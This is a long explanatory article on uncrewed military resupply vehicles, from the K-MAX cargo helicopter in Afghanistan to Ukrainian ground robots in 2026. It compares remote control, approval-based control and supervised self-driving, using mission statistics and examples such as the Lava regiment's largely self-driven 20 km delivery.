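# Autonomous resupply vehicles in military operations: reliability, human oversight and responsibility

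## The vehicles, what they carry and how people control them

An autonomous resupply vehicle is an uncrewed aircraft or ground vehicle that carries troops supplies such as ammunition, water, food, batteries and building materials. It often carries a wounded soldier on the way back. Armies and manufacturers use "autonomous" loosely, for helicopters that fly a programmed route by satellite navigation, trucks that follow a truck with a human driver, and small tracked machines that a soldier steers from a shelter by watching a screen. The term "ground robot", or "unmanned ground vehicle" (UGV), also covers both remotely driven and self-driving machines.

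The US Marine Corps sent an unmanned cargo helicopter to Afghanistan in 2011. Ukraine now uses unmanned resupply vehicles on a far larger scale, mostly much smaller ones. In October 2026, its forces recorded more than 31,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots.

### From the truck to the trench

Last-mile resupply means carrying supplies from the last point that ordinary trucks can reach to the troops who need them, often over much more than a mile. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes this chain in Ukraine. Large trucks unload at distribution points in the rear. Soldiers move the load into pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and then onto their backs. Each transfer reduces how much a single trip can carry, so the number of trips rises closer to the enemy, and Russian reconnaissance can detect their pattern.

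In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, Vasyl Korenovskyi, a director at the Ukrainian robot maker RoverTech, says that moving 500 kg to a position on foot in the final stage can take up to ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kg each. One driver could easily move that load in a pickup, but carrying it on foot exposes up to ten people on the most dangerous stretch of the route.

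That stretch is the kill zone, the belt near the front where drones or artillery can quickly find and hit whatever moves. UNIAN's *Сили безпілотних систем встановили рекорд* (2026) gives its width as up to 30 km. Small attack drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera (first-person-view, or FPV, drones) keep ordinary vehicles almost entirely out of it, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Bidochko cites soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions. UNITED24 Media adds that in some sectors, getting to the front line can be more dangerous than holding it. The drones also increase demand for supplies, because units that scatter and dig in to survive need more batteries, electronic-warfare equipment and construction material, in more places.

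Casualties travel back along the same route. Korenovskyi estimates that one wounded soldier may need a medic and two stretcher-bearers, which puts three more people at risk.

An uncrewed supply vehicle can be useful without entirely replacing any of these people. Soldiers still load it at one end and unload it at the other, and it only has to cross the exposed ground between them. Many loads are small enough for it to carry. Ukraine's armed forces recently began testing a module for delivery requests in Delta, their battlefield-management software. A unit lists what it needs, and the software tracks the request from approval to confirmed delivery, which soldiers previously did through phone calls and chat messages. UA.News' *У бойовій системі DELTA запрацювало відстеження доставки майна на позиції* reported on 4 December 2026 that the module handled more than 10,000 requests in its first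 month and a half, for almost 500 tonnes in all. That averages a little under 50 kg per request, about what one soldier can carry.

### Four kinds of vehicle

Full-size unmanned helicopters lift the most and fly the farthest of the aircraft. The best documented is the K-MAX, which can lift 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) at sea level and stay up for as long as 12 hours. Thin, hot air reduces the load, so in Afghanistan the K-MAX carried up to 4,500 pounds (2,000 kg). In trials, Boeing's A160T Hummingbird, the K-MAX's rival for the Marine Corps contract, made round trips of 150 nautical miles (280 km) with 1,250 pounds (570 kg) slung beneath it. Helicopters of this size fly at well over 100 km/h. Several, including the K-MAX, are optionally piloted, meaning they can fly with a pilot or with nobody aboard.

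Cargo multicopters are electric drones with four or more rotors. They carry from around ten to several tens of kilograms over perhaps ten or twenty kilometres in minutes. Bidochko reports that heavy multicopters in Ukraine deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water that some of the most forward positions receive. Their great advantage is that they fly over the craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins that a ground vehicle has to cross.

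Small ground robots run on wheels or tracks and carry more per trip. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives the usual load as 200 to 300 kg, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports up to 450 pounds (about 200 kg) per mission for one Ukrainian brigade. Typical speeds reach 15 km/h, but real journeys are much slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot took over 12 hours to collect a casualty from about 12 km away, averaging some 2 km/h there and back. It survived a drone strike and briefly lost contact on the way. Many early models were designed for a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes through the kill zone now run to 15 or 20 km and sometimes more. The larger VATAG carries 2 tonnes, tows 12 tonnes and has a range of 100 km, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's VATAG Ground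 Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours*.

Automated trucks work further back than the other three kinds of vehicle, carrying supplies to the point where the last mile begins. In a leader-follower convoy, a person drives the lead truck and each automated truck follows the path of the vehicle ahead. Each has the payload, range and speed of the truck it is built on, so it can carry several tonnes over hundreds of kilometres of road. Automated trucks reduce the number of drivers needed on the long haul, whereas the other vehicles mainly spare soldiers the deadly last mile.

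### The K-MAX in Afghanistan, 2011 to 2014

The Marines turned to unmanned cargo flights because their outposts in southern Afghanistan depended on truck convoys, which were targets for roadside bombs and ambushes. Major Kyle O'Connor, who led the first detachment, told the U.S. Marine Corps news service that the Marines "wanted to get trucks off the road". Crewed helicopters were the usual alternative, but every force in the country was short of them.

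Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos* covers the programme from its first trials. In 2009 the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory asked for an unmanned aircraft that could deliver at least 2,500 pounds (1,100 kg) from one forward base to another in under six hours, three days running. The K-MAX and the Hummingbird competed. Kaman Aerospace had built the K-MAX as a crewed helicopter for logging, and Lockheed Martin adapted it to fly without a pilot. In December 2010 the Navy bought two of each aircraft so that it could deploy one design the following autumn even if the other failed. The Hummingbird was grounded at the time after a crash in Belize. In its assessment at Yuma, Arizona, in August 2011, the K-MAX had to move 6,000 pounds a day for five days and delivered 33,400 pounds (15 tonnes) in total, according to *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road*, a release from the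 US Naval Air Systems Command.

For each delivery, Marines packed the cargo into a sling and hung it from a hook under the K-MAX helicopter. A pilot climbed in to start the engine and then climbed out, because the K-MAX was a converted crewed aircraft and could not start or shut down without a pilot. An operator then launched it using a rugged laptop and a video-game controller. It flew to programmed coordinates by satellite navigation, at night and above the range of small arms. At the destination it set the load down and released it automatically. During the Yuma tests the rotors raised so much dust that people on the ground lost sight of the helicopter, but the automatic release still put the cargo in the right place. Most of the staff worked at the main base, but the plan also placed operators at the outposts that received the cargo.

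On 17 December 2011 a K-MAX carried roughly 3,500 pounds (1,600 kg) of food and other supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne, the first mission of a planned six-month trial by the Marines. According to the detachment's own account in NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’* (2012), two aircraft flew 485 sorties and 525 hours in that first period, with about six sorties a night. Turning the helicopter round took 20 minutes at first, because the pilot had to get in, shut it down for refuelling and a new load, and start it again. Later the Marines received permission to hook up cargo while the K-MAX hovered above them, which cut the time to six or seven minutes. This method required care, because the two intermeshing rotors tilt downwards at the sides and sweep close to anyone standing nearby. It also let the aircraft bring cargo back instead of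 returning empty.

O'Connor said that the K-MAX was fully mission capable 90 percent of the time, with bad weather accounting for half of the remainder and maintenance and scheduling for the other half. That figure measures how often the aircraft was ready to fly, not the share of deliveries that arrived. He complained that the controls were too simple, because the designers had meant them for an untrained Marine and trained operators could have handled far more control than the interface gave them. He also complained that the detachment lacked a remote switch to turn the helicopter off.

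The Marines extended the trial several times. Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) reports that the two aircraft that came home had flown more than 1,950 sorties and 2,150 hours and had delivered 4.5 million pounds (about 2,000 tonnes) of cargo. Lockheed Martin (2014) gave the same weight but claimed "thousands" of delivery missions, which is an exaggeration unless many sorties served several outposts. The average load was about 2,300 pounds (1,050 kg), well under half of the advertised maximum. It was higher in the first six months, when 485 sorties moved about 1.6 million pounds, or 3,300 pounds each. Towards the end, the K-MAX was hauling blast barriers and other material out of outposts that the Marines were closing (Marine Corps Times, 2014).

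One K-MAX crashed during an autonomous delivery in June 2013, without injuring anyone. In July 2014 the Marines put the aircraft into storage, with no decision about what would follow.

### Ukraine in 2026

Ukrainian units log their ground-robot missions in Delta, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify them. Units earn points for verified missions and can spend the points on equipment. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's monthly totals for supply and evacuation missions:

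| Month (2026) | Ground-robot missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The October figure comes to about a thousand missions a day, more than four times the January rate. Missions were already rising before January, from 2,931 in November 2025 to 5,251 in December, according to Brave1 figures in Kabachynskyi (2026), *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), published in September, differs from the table by only a handful of missions in June, July and August. As of 5 December 2026, October was the latest month with a published count. UA.News reports that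 units now file about 35,000 logistics reports a month for ground robots, which suggests that the growth has continued, but a filed report is not a verified mission. The counts include only successful missions, so they don't show how many vehicles failed to arrive.

Much of the growth comes from new users. Bidochko writes that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Dividing the ministry's mission totals by those numbers gives 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit's use of robots barely changed between those months. The supply of machines has also grown. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute, and the Defence Ministry had contracted for over 22,000 more by mid-2026. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in April that robots should eventually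 carry out all front-line logistics.

Some units are close to that already. Ground robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. About 19 in 20 of the brigade's ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation. The brigade also says that robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead from the battlefield. These leading units are not representative of the army as a whole. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) estimates that ground robots carry out no more than 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations.

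Aerial drones make far more supply runs than ground robots. On 1 October 2026, Delta's mission-planning module held records of over 1.02 million logistics missions by aerial drones and almost 168,000 by ground robots, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026). (The ground figure is higher than the combined monthly totals for January to September, about 140,000. The module's records may go back into 2025, but LB.ua gives no starting date.) That is about six flights for every ground run, but a ground robot typically carries many times the load of a multicopter, so ground robots may well deliver more by weight.

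### Four ways to control one delivery

Suppose a ground robot has to carry 250 kg of ammunition along 15 km of track to an infantry position, leave it there and come back. How much a person is involved can vary widely.

Under direct remote control, a person steers the vehicle continuously over a video and data link. The operator uses its camera to find a way around each crater, stops under trees when a drone appears, parks beside the dugout and drives the vehicle back once the soldiers have unloaded it. The outward journey takes an hour at top speed and usually takes several. Throughout, the operator can do little else and the link has to stay connected.

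With a human in the loop, the vehicle takes no consequential step unless a person performs or approves it. The vehicle might follow the track by itself, but when it comes to an open road, or finds the track blocked and computes a way round, it stops, signals the operator and waits for approval. It also needs approval before leaving the ammunition at the position. Direct remote control is the extreme case, in which the person performs every step.

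With a human on the loop, the vehicle acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. The operator approves the destination and route before departure. After that, the robot crosses the road, goes round the blockage and drops the load unless the operator intervenes. This differs from the previous arrangement when the operator does not respond. If the operator is looking at another screen when the robot reaches the road, a supervised robot drives across, perhaps into a minefield that the operator would have recognised, whereas a robot that needs approval waits at the edge, perhaps in full view of the enemy.

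In unsupervised operation, the vehicle carries out its task with no person watching or able to intervene. People still choose the load, destination and route and write the rules for handling obstacles, but they do all of this before departure. The unit learns how the delivery went when the soldiers at the position report that they have the ammunition, or when the vehicle returns or fails to return.

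A single trip can mix these modes. On a K-MAX test flight in Utah in early 2010, the helicopter flew itself to three programmed points and released a load at each, then a ground operator took manual control for the fourth at the customer's request. A vehicle can also change mode without its operators choosing it. A supervised robot with instructions to carry on if its link fails becomes unsupervised when that happens, and the enemy may have chosen the moment by jamming the link.

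Most of the supply vehicles that people call autonomous are at the first of these levels. Ground robots in Ukraine "are mostly still remotely operated", according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026), and any automation they have tends to serve narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, likewise told UNITED24 Media that the operator drives the robot remotely and makes the key decisions. Bidochko, writing in September, found that most so-called autonomous systems follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles, and quoted an estimate by the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. That figure is one executive's guess and covers weapons as well as supply vehicles, but it agrees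 with the other accounts. There are exceptions. Ukraine's Lava regiment reports that one of its robots drove nearly 20 km to a combat task without an operator's intervention, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand.

The K-MAX flew its routes by itself in 2011, but fifteen years later most ground robots still cannot drive theirs without an operator. The K-MAX met few obstacles in the air above Helmand, whereas a battlefield track has mud, wire, wreckage and fresh craters. A computer that can handle these obstacles makes the robot more expensive and complex if it is carried on board, and if it is located elsewhere, it depends on the same link that the operator needs. Remote driving keeps the driver out of the kill zone but does little to reduce the number of people needed, since each additional vehicle generally requires another operator.

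Armies that want more from these vehicles can take one of three views on how much control people should keep. The first is that a person should control every vehicle at all times, by steering it or by approving each consequential step. The second is that vehicles should drive or fly themselves while one person supervises several and steps in when something goes wrong. The third and most permissive is that a vehicle should be able to finish its delivery alone, at least when nobody can contact it. Part of the disagreement is factual, about how often and why deliveries fail under each arrangement, what a vehicle should do when it loses its link, and whether a remote operator can notice trouble and act in time when supervising one vehicle or ten. The rest is about how bad a failure is compared with sending soldiers instead, how well uncrewed vehicles work alongside crewed trucks, aircraft and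 troops on foot, and who is responsible when an unarmed machine hurts someone.

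## The case for a person controlling every vehicle throughout

Supporters of constant human control argue that terrain and enemy action create situations that no designer foresaw, and that people handle these better than current software does. Having a named operator also keeps responsibility clear, because an identifiable person made each decision. Remote control already removes most of the danger by taking the driver out of the vehicle, so removing the operator as well would gain little. The operator does not have to steer every metre, as long as a person approves each consequential step.

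Some of the heaviest users of ground robots take this position. "Grek" commands a ground-robot company in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment ("Kraken"), which already relies on robots for most deliveries, yet he says humans must be involved in decisions. Robots can handle the most hazardous parts of a mission, he says, "while humans provide judgment, control, and responsibility". News Anyway carries the fullest version of his remarks, which seem to come from a Business Insider interview. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine deploys combat robots into kill zone, Business Insider says* (2026) summarised that interview in June. "Gurni", a senior operator in the Khartia corps, told Kyiv Post that "technology can be deceived", in an interview that also appears as Lucorg's *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* His objection is to present machines, since he does expect a fully automated battlefield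 in the fairly distant future, once all the systems share one architecture and can tell friend from foe.

### Surprises, and who handles them better

A military resupply vehicle, unlike a self-driving taxi, faces an enemy who may study its habits in order to destroy it. The National Academies' *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a workshop summary, states that an intelligent adversary makes prediction so hard that operators have to stay in the control loop. If a robot always goes round a fallen tree on the left, for example, the enemy can put a mine there.

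Terrain causes problems for ground robots even without enemy action. "Nazar", who commands a ground-robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that many platforms that did well in tests struggle at the front because mud clogs their wheels and their electronics fail. In *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Step In Where Medics Can’t on Ukraine’s Frontlines*, an article for the policy institute CEPA, Kirichenko describes power lines from abandoned villages tangling in the running gear. The crew he follows, from the 92nd Assault Brigade, often loses satellite positioning and steers by trees, towers and roads, with a small drone guiding them from overhead. In the 42nd Mechanized Brigade, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*, pilots regularly keep a robot still for hours until the Russian drones leave.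 To decide when to move again, pilots need a sense of what the enemy is doing, which the robot's cameras may not provide.

Evidence that software can't do this is getting old. Pace, Cogan and colleagues (2014), in *Technologies for low-bandwidth high-latency unmanned ground vehicle control*, judged that robots would lack contextual understanding for the foreseeable future. Twelve years later, the Lava regiment's robot drove itself along its pre-scanned route. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a much longer AI-driven operation, which the manufacturer calls the first of its kind. Those drives weaken the claim that only a person can follow a battlefield track, but they provide less evidence about whether software can recognise an ambush its developers never imagined.

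Human operators are also less unpredictable than the argument assumes. The commander of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told Euromaidan Press, in *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, that he had seen operators send supply robots along the same route for half a year, which made it easy for attack drones to wait for them. A program that chose at random among several routes would have been harder to predict. Only good operators offer the advantage of unpredictability, and Ukraine has too few of them.

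### Responsibility and the danger that remains

An investigator can ask the person who steered the robot or approved its last move what they saw and why they acted. If software chose the move, the investigator has to look at the developer, whoever set the route and the commander who sent the robot out. Small Wars Journal quotes a Ukrainian official who wants people kept in the decision loop because civilians, including children, still live in areas where the army is operating. The concern is most serious for armed robots, but a loaded cargo robot can also run someone over.

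However, a log that names the operator doesn't guarantee fair blame. An operator whose video is blurred and half a second late may be the obvious person to hold responsible for a collision that nobody could have avoided with that video. Whether it is fair to blame the operator therefore depends partly on how well remote driving works.

The claim about danger is strongly supported for the driver. Andrii Kushnerov, a platoon commander in the 59th Assault Brigade, told Business Insider that a human driver on such a delivery would face "a huge chance" of being killed, according to RBC-Ukraine. RAND notes that a drone that destroys a remotely driven robot does not kill its operator. In Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*, "Hornet", a soldier in a robot unit, estimates that the unit's supply runs save about thirteen soldiers' lives a week, though nobody can know how many would have died. Mykola Zinkevych,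 who commands the robot unit NC13, told TechRadar that a robot should go wherever the risk to a human is high. His reasoning supports getting people off the road, but doesn't by itself require a person to control the robot.

Resupply robots still leave soldiers in some danger. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walking several kilometres under the threat of drones to recover robots that had flat batteries or were stuck in mud. The 92nd Brigade's crew needs a van driver to bring the robot towards the front, and he carries a shotgun against drones. Soldiers would still have to do both jobs if software replaced the operator, which helps the case for keeping the operator.

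Operators can also be targets. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Russian forces were targeting attack-drone pilots as more valuable than infantry. A robot operator on a satellite link can sit much farther back than one who depends on short-range radio, so the claim that removing the operator gains little safety holds best for crews with a long-range link. The claim also leaves out the larger gains from removing the operator, which would be saving labour and no longer depending on the link.

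### From the camera to the brakes

In direct remote control, a camera on the vehicle captures an image and an encoder compresses it. The link carries it to the operator's station, which decodes it and shows it on a screen. The operator notices a hazard, such as a crater, decides what to do and moves the controls. The command travels back over the link to the vehicle, where actuators (the devices that turn the wheels, drive the motors and apply the brakes) carry it out. Each step takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving throughout.

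At 10 km/h a vehicle covers 2.8 metres a second. Suppose that the equipment and the link together add half a second of delay and the operator takes one second to react. The robot then travels 1.5 × 2.8, or about 4 metres, before it even begins to brake. Braking adds more. The total stopping distance is

d = v × (delay + reaction time) + v² ÷ 2a

where v is the speed and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the vehicle. The table assumes that a is 2 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for loose ground.

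| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance | Movement between images, 10 a second | Movement between images, 4 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2.1 m | 2.6 m | 14 cm | 35 cm |
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.1 m | 28 cm | 69 cm |
| 15 km/h | 6.3 m | 10.6 m | 42 cm | 1.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 8.3 m | 16.0 m | 56 cm | 1.4 m |

Delay impairs steering as well as braking. An operator who turns the controls and sees nothing happen for half a second tends to turn them further. The vehicle then swings too far, and the operator's correction also comes late. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) suggests that steering can deteriorate abruptly as delay increases. In 180 simulated drives with controlled delays, the vehicle kept to its lane reliably when the image took less than about 150 milliseconds to arrive, but few drives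 reached the end at delays beyond 225 milliseconds. Delaying the steering commands as well caused failures sooner.

In those tests, an automatic lane-keeping program steered the vehicle over a simulated link with constant delay and no lost data. A person might tolerate more delay by slowing down or stopping until the picture catches up. On a real link, where the delay varies, less delay might be tolerable.

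### What the operator can see

Drivers judge distance partly by comparing the views from their two eyes and partly by moving their heads. A single camera gives them neither cue. Its low position adds to the problem, because at a shallow viewing angle a ditch can look like a dark stripe. From a camera half a metre above the track, the line of sight to a point five metres ahead meets the ground at less than 6 degrees, compared with about 18 degrees for a standing adult.

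In a Modern War Institute article, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes spending nearly forty minutes in Afghanistan in 2013 inching a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched between the cameras and tried to work out the shape of the ground, while his team waited in the open. A camera high on a mast gave him the overview he needed. Drones above Ukrainian supply robots now provide the same overview, but they also need someone to fly them.

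More cameras need more bandwidth, the amount of data the link can carry each second. Ukrainian units mostly drive distant robots over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a terminal on a robot may get as little as 10 megabits a second. That is enough to stream a film, because the player stores several seconds of video in advance to cover gaps in the connection, but storing video for a driver would delay what the driver sees by the same amount. Video shot while moving over rough ground is also hard to compress, because most of the picture changes from one image to the next. When bandwidth runs short, the system has to send fewer images or less detailed ones.

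Sending too few images can also leave the operator less aware of the vehicle's surroundings. Researchers at the University of Colorado had an operator search unfamiliar ground for painted targets using only the video from a small rover, and they varied the frame rate, the number of images a second, at random between trials. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) puts the minimum usable rate at 4 to 6 images a second. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) cites earlier research in which frame rate mattered more for awareness of the surroundings than resolution or colour. The Colorado minimum applies to exploring at a rover's pace, and a driver hurrying through the kill zone probably needs a higher rate. The operator also needs enough detail there to tell a mine from a stone.

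Poor video limits speed by shortening the distance at which the operator recognises a hazard. With the same delay and brakes as in the table, an operator who can recognise a mine 10 metres away can drive at up to 14 km/h and still stop in time. If poor video cuts that distance to 5 metres, the limit drops to under 9 km/h, and at 3 metres it drops to under 6 km/h.

These figures fit what Ukrainian developers report. Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* quotes the technology entrepreneur Andriy Dovbenko as saying that limited bandwidth holds robots to about 10 km/h, so crossing a 20 km danger zone takes up to two hours. He would like at least 20 km/h. An operator who slows down to avoid craters gives enemy drones more time to find the robot.

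### The costs, and what supporters reply

One operator per vehicle is often not enough. The 92nd Brigade's robot has a driver and a second soldier who navigates. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that a ground-robot mission typically takes a team of soldiers to supervise and support it. Missions in the 42nd Brigade last from a few hours to several days, and even while the robot stands still, someone has to watch for when it should move. Training new operators is slow. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that experienced instructors are scarce and that the best methods go out of date in about six months. A robot manufacturer added that Ukraine trains drone pilots on simulators but has none for ground robots.

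Supporters can answer that the labour is still worthwhile. If each of October's 1,013 daily robot missions took two people five hours, the work would occupy roughly 1,270 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting those who load, repair and recover the machines. A large army could spare that many. Unlike soldiers who carry loads on foot, the operators also work from a shelter and can hand over to colleagues when they tire. But ten times as many missions would need ten times as many operators, nearly 13,000, in an army that is already short of soldiers.

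Constant control also needs a reliable connection. Eugene, the company commander in Kirichenko's article, once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 km of the kill zone. The trip took two and a half hours because the Starlink connection dropped every five metres. Overhead trees, the robot's own vibration and Russian jamming can all interrupt the signal.

Crews usually respond to the risk of losing contact with a vehicle by adding more links. Eugene's unit gave one robot 16 connection points and software that switches to the best of them. The unit's ground network normally reaches about 7 km, and a small aircraft carrying a transmitter can extend that to 30 km. Other crews use fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, though a blast can cut it and its length limits how far the robot can go. These measures make a lost connection less likely, but they give the crew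 more equipment to maintain, and an enemy can attack the relays.

Supporters have a better answer to delay, which is to let the vehicle do more of the driving while the operator still makes the decisions. A half-second delay matters little when a robot has already stopped at the edge of a road and is waiting for permission to cross. The Lava regiment's soldiers told UA.News that software lets operators pay less attention to steering and more to mines and ambushes, where human judgement is supposed to be strongest. However, the robot still needs a working link whenever it asks for approval. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, also expected remote driving to remain an important default mode even for autonomous vehicles, so an army would still have to train people to drive the difficult stretches remotely.

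## The case for one person supervising vehicles that drive or fly themselves

Steering a robot through the kill zone can take nearly all of an operator's attention. People who favour supervision want software to steer so that the operator can concentrate on the route, the threats along it and whether to abort. The Khartia corps made this argument in a statement published by Interfax-Ukraine, saying that driving a ground robot takes hours of concentration and that any error can doom the mission. An operator watching for the next rut on a shaky video may not notice a drone following the robot.

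Developers of autonomous cargo helicopters make the same argument about pilots. In Lockheed Martin's *How Autonomous Black Hawks Will Transform Front-Line Resupply* (2025), Jay Macklin, a retired Army pilot at the company's helicopter subsidiary, Sikorsky, says that pilots can hand over the controls "when they need to focus on the mission". Sikorsky has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the software, but Ukrainian units that use ground robots in combat have reached the same view.

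Software on the vehicle can also react without waiting for the link. With the delay, reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a remote driver would need 16 metres to stop a robot travelling at 20 km/h. Software that takes 0.2 seconds to detect a crater and start braking would need about 9 metres. That advantage depends on the software recognising the crater as reliably as the driver would. Autonomy could save labour too. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Ukrainian developers are adding it so that one operator can run several drones or ground robots.

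The case for supervision does not depend on software having better judgement than a person. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not 100 percent autonomy, according to UNIAN. But the supervisor has to notice problems in time, because a supervised vehicle carries on unless someone stops it.

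### The Lava regiment's mission

In October 2026 the Lava regiment sent a cargo robot along a 20 km supply route on the Kharkiv front, and software did most of the driving. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* describes the mission. First, a separate robot travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Software turned the measurements into a 3D model of the terrain. The cargo robot then followed the model, while its cameras detected the road, the verges and any obstacles, and its software controlled the steering. The operator could correct the track and set speeds for particular stretches.

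Vehicles that follow a 3D model usually find their position by matching sensor data to it, which helps where jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. The cameras have to handle any changes since the scan. The company Apex AI develops the software, and the regiment helped write the requirements and ran the field tests.

The robot drove itself for 18.6 km, or 93 percent of the route, and an operator drove the other 1.4 km. The regiment's announcement gave no reason for the takeover. If the operator had planned to drive that stretch, perhaps the final approach to the position, the software did everything the crew asked of it. If the robot got stuck or was about to drive into a ditch, the mission succeeded only because someone was watching and had a working link.

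By late November, press accounts were leaving out the 1.4 km. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* described an autonomous combat mission of nearly 20 km. UNIAN, citing that article, and UA.News both wrote that the robot had travelled without human intervention. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) described the robot in its headline as covering the distance "with no one steering". "Nearly 20 km" is a fair description of the distance the software drove, but the claim that nobody intervened contradicts the regiment's own figures. The mission was a supervised delivery, so it is not evidence that a robot can finish such a trip alone.

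It may not have been the first of its kind either. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore says its AI Kit drove robots for the Achilles brigade on a 17-hour front-line route, and it dates its first combat mission to the summer, according to Katola. In a November interview, Tencore said the summer mission was "maybe" the world's first.

Censor.NET quotes Andrii Kopach, who commands the Lava regiment's ground-robot battalion, as saying that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". LB.ua reports that he also thinks self-driving makes it easier to cross stretches that are hard to drive remotely at speed or where the link may drop. The regiment expects the greatest benefit in evacuating the wounded, which Kopach names as the next step. He also wants one dispatcher to manage several robots at once. The October mission used a single cargo robot, so it didn't test whether one person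 can manage several.

### Maps that go out of date

A robot that follows a scanned route relies on the route staying much as it was. Near the front, a shell can crater the track an hour after the scan, or a drone can drop a mine on it. A wreck from the previous night's delivery may block the only gap in a treeline. Each change makes the scan less useful, and the route changes fastest where the fighting is heaviest.

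Mapping the route also puts equipment at risk. The scanning robot has to cross the same ground under the same drones before any cargo moves, and an enemy who spots it learns where later deliveries are likely to go. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian platoon commander known as "Miami" told the Associated Press that the cost of robots adds up when three or four are destroyed in a week. If scanning needs a remote driver, the crew still has to drive the hardest trip.

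Whether the scan is worth it depends on how many deliveries use it. If one scan lasts for ten deliveries, one trip in eleven is a scanning trip. If the track changes so much that every delivery needs a new scan, half of all trips are scanning trips, and robots must make twice as many trips across the kill zone to deliver the same cargo. But using one route for ten deliveries gives the enemy time to learn it and lie in wait. A unit could scan several routes and alternate between them, but that would take more scanning trips.

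Supporters of the method can reply that the model doesn't need to be perfect, because the cameras look for obstacles as the robot drives and an operator can take over when the track has changed too much. Crews can also check a route from the air just before a delivery. Kyiv Post describes a Ukrainian brigade that always flies a drone ahead of an evacuation robot to scout its route. The same flight could show a new crater or wreck, though not always a mine, and the drone usually needs its own pilot. Buried mines are a weaker objection to supervision than they seem, since a remote driver watching video can't see them either. An operator who no longer has to steer might have more time to notice freshly dug earth in the drone's picture.

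The method therefore seems to work best on the rear part of a route, where the ground changes slowly and many deliveries share a track. Close to the infantry positions, crews may need to take over or scan so often that the method saves them little work.

Some ground systems need less preparation from their crews. US soldiers used two ULTRA off-road vehicles, made by the American company Overland AI, in 15 missions at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. Santora (2025), in *AI on the battlefield*, reports that some operators planned two simultaneous missions, with over 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle, in under three minutes. Others gave vehicles new tasks during a mission in response to enemy activity. These were engineering tasks, such as breaching obstacles, on a training ground with a simulated enemy. The Army also tried ULTRA for off-road supply delivery in Georgia in July 2025, according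 to SAE International's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype* (2025).

### How a supervised helicopter lands

Aircraft don't need a detailed map of the ground, but a cargo helicopter that lands has to find a safe spot. The K-MAX avoided this by releasing its load from a hook. If the US Navy's unmanned MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter loses its link, it can land by itself at a preplanned point, but it doesn't check what is there, according to Costello, Jewell and Xu in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*.

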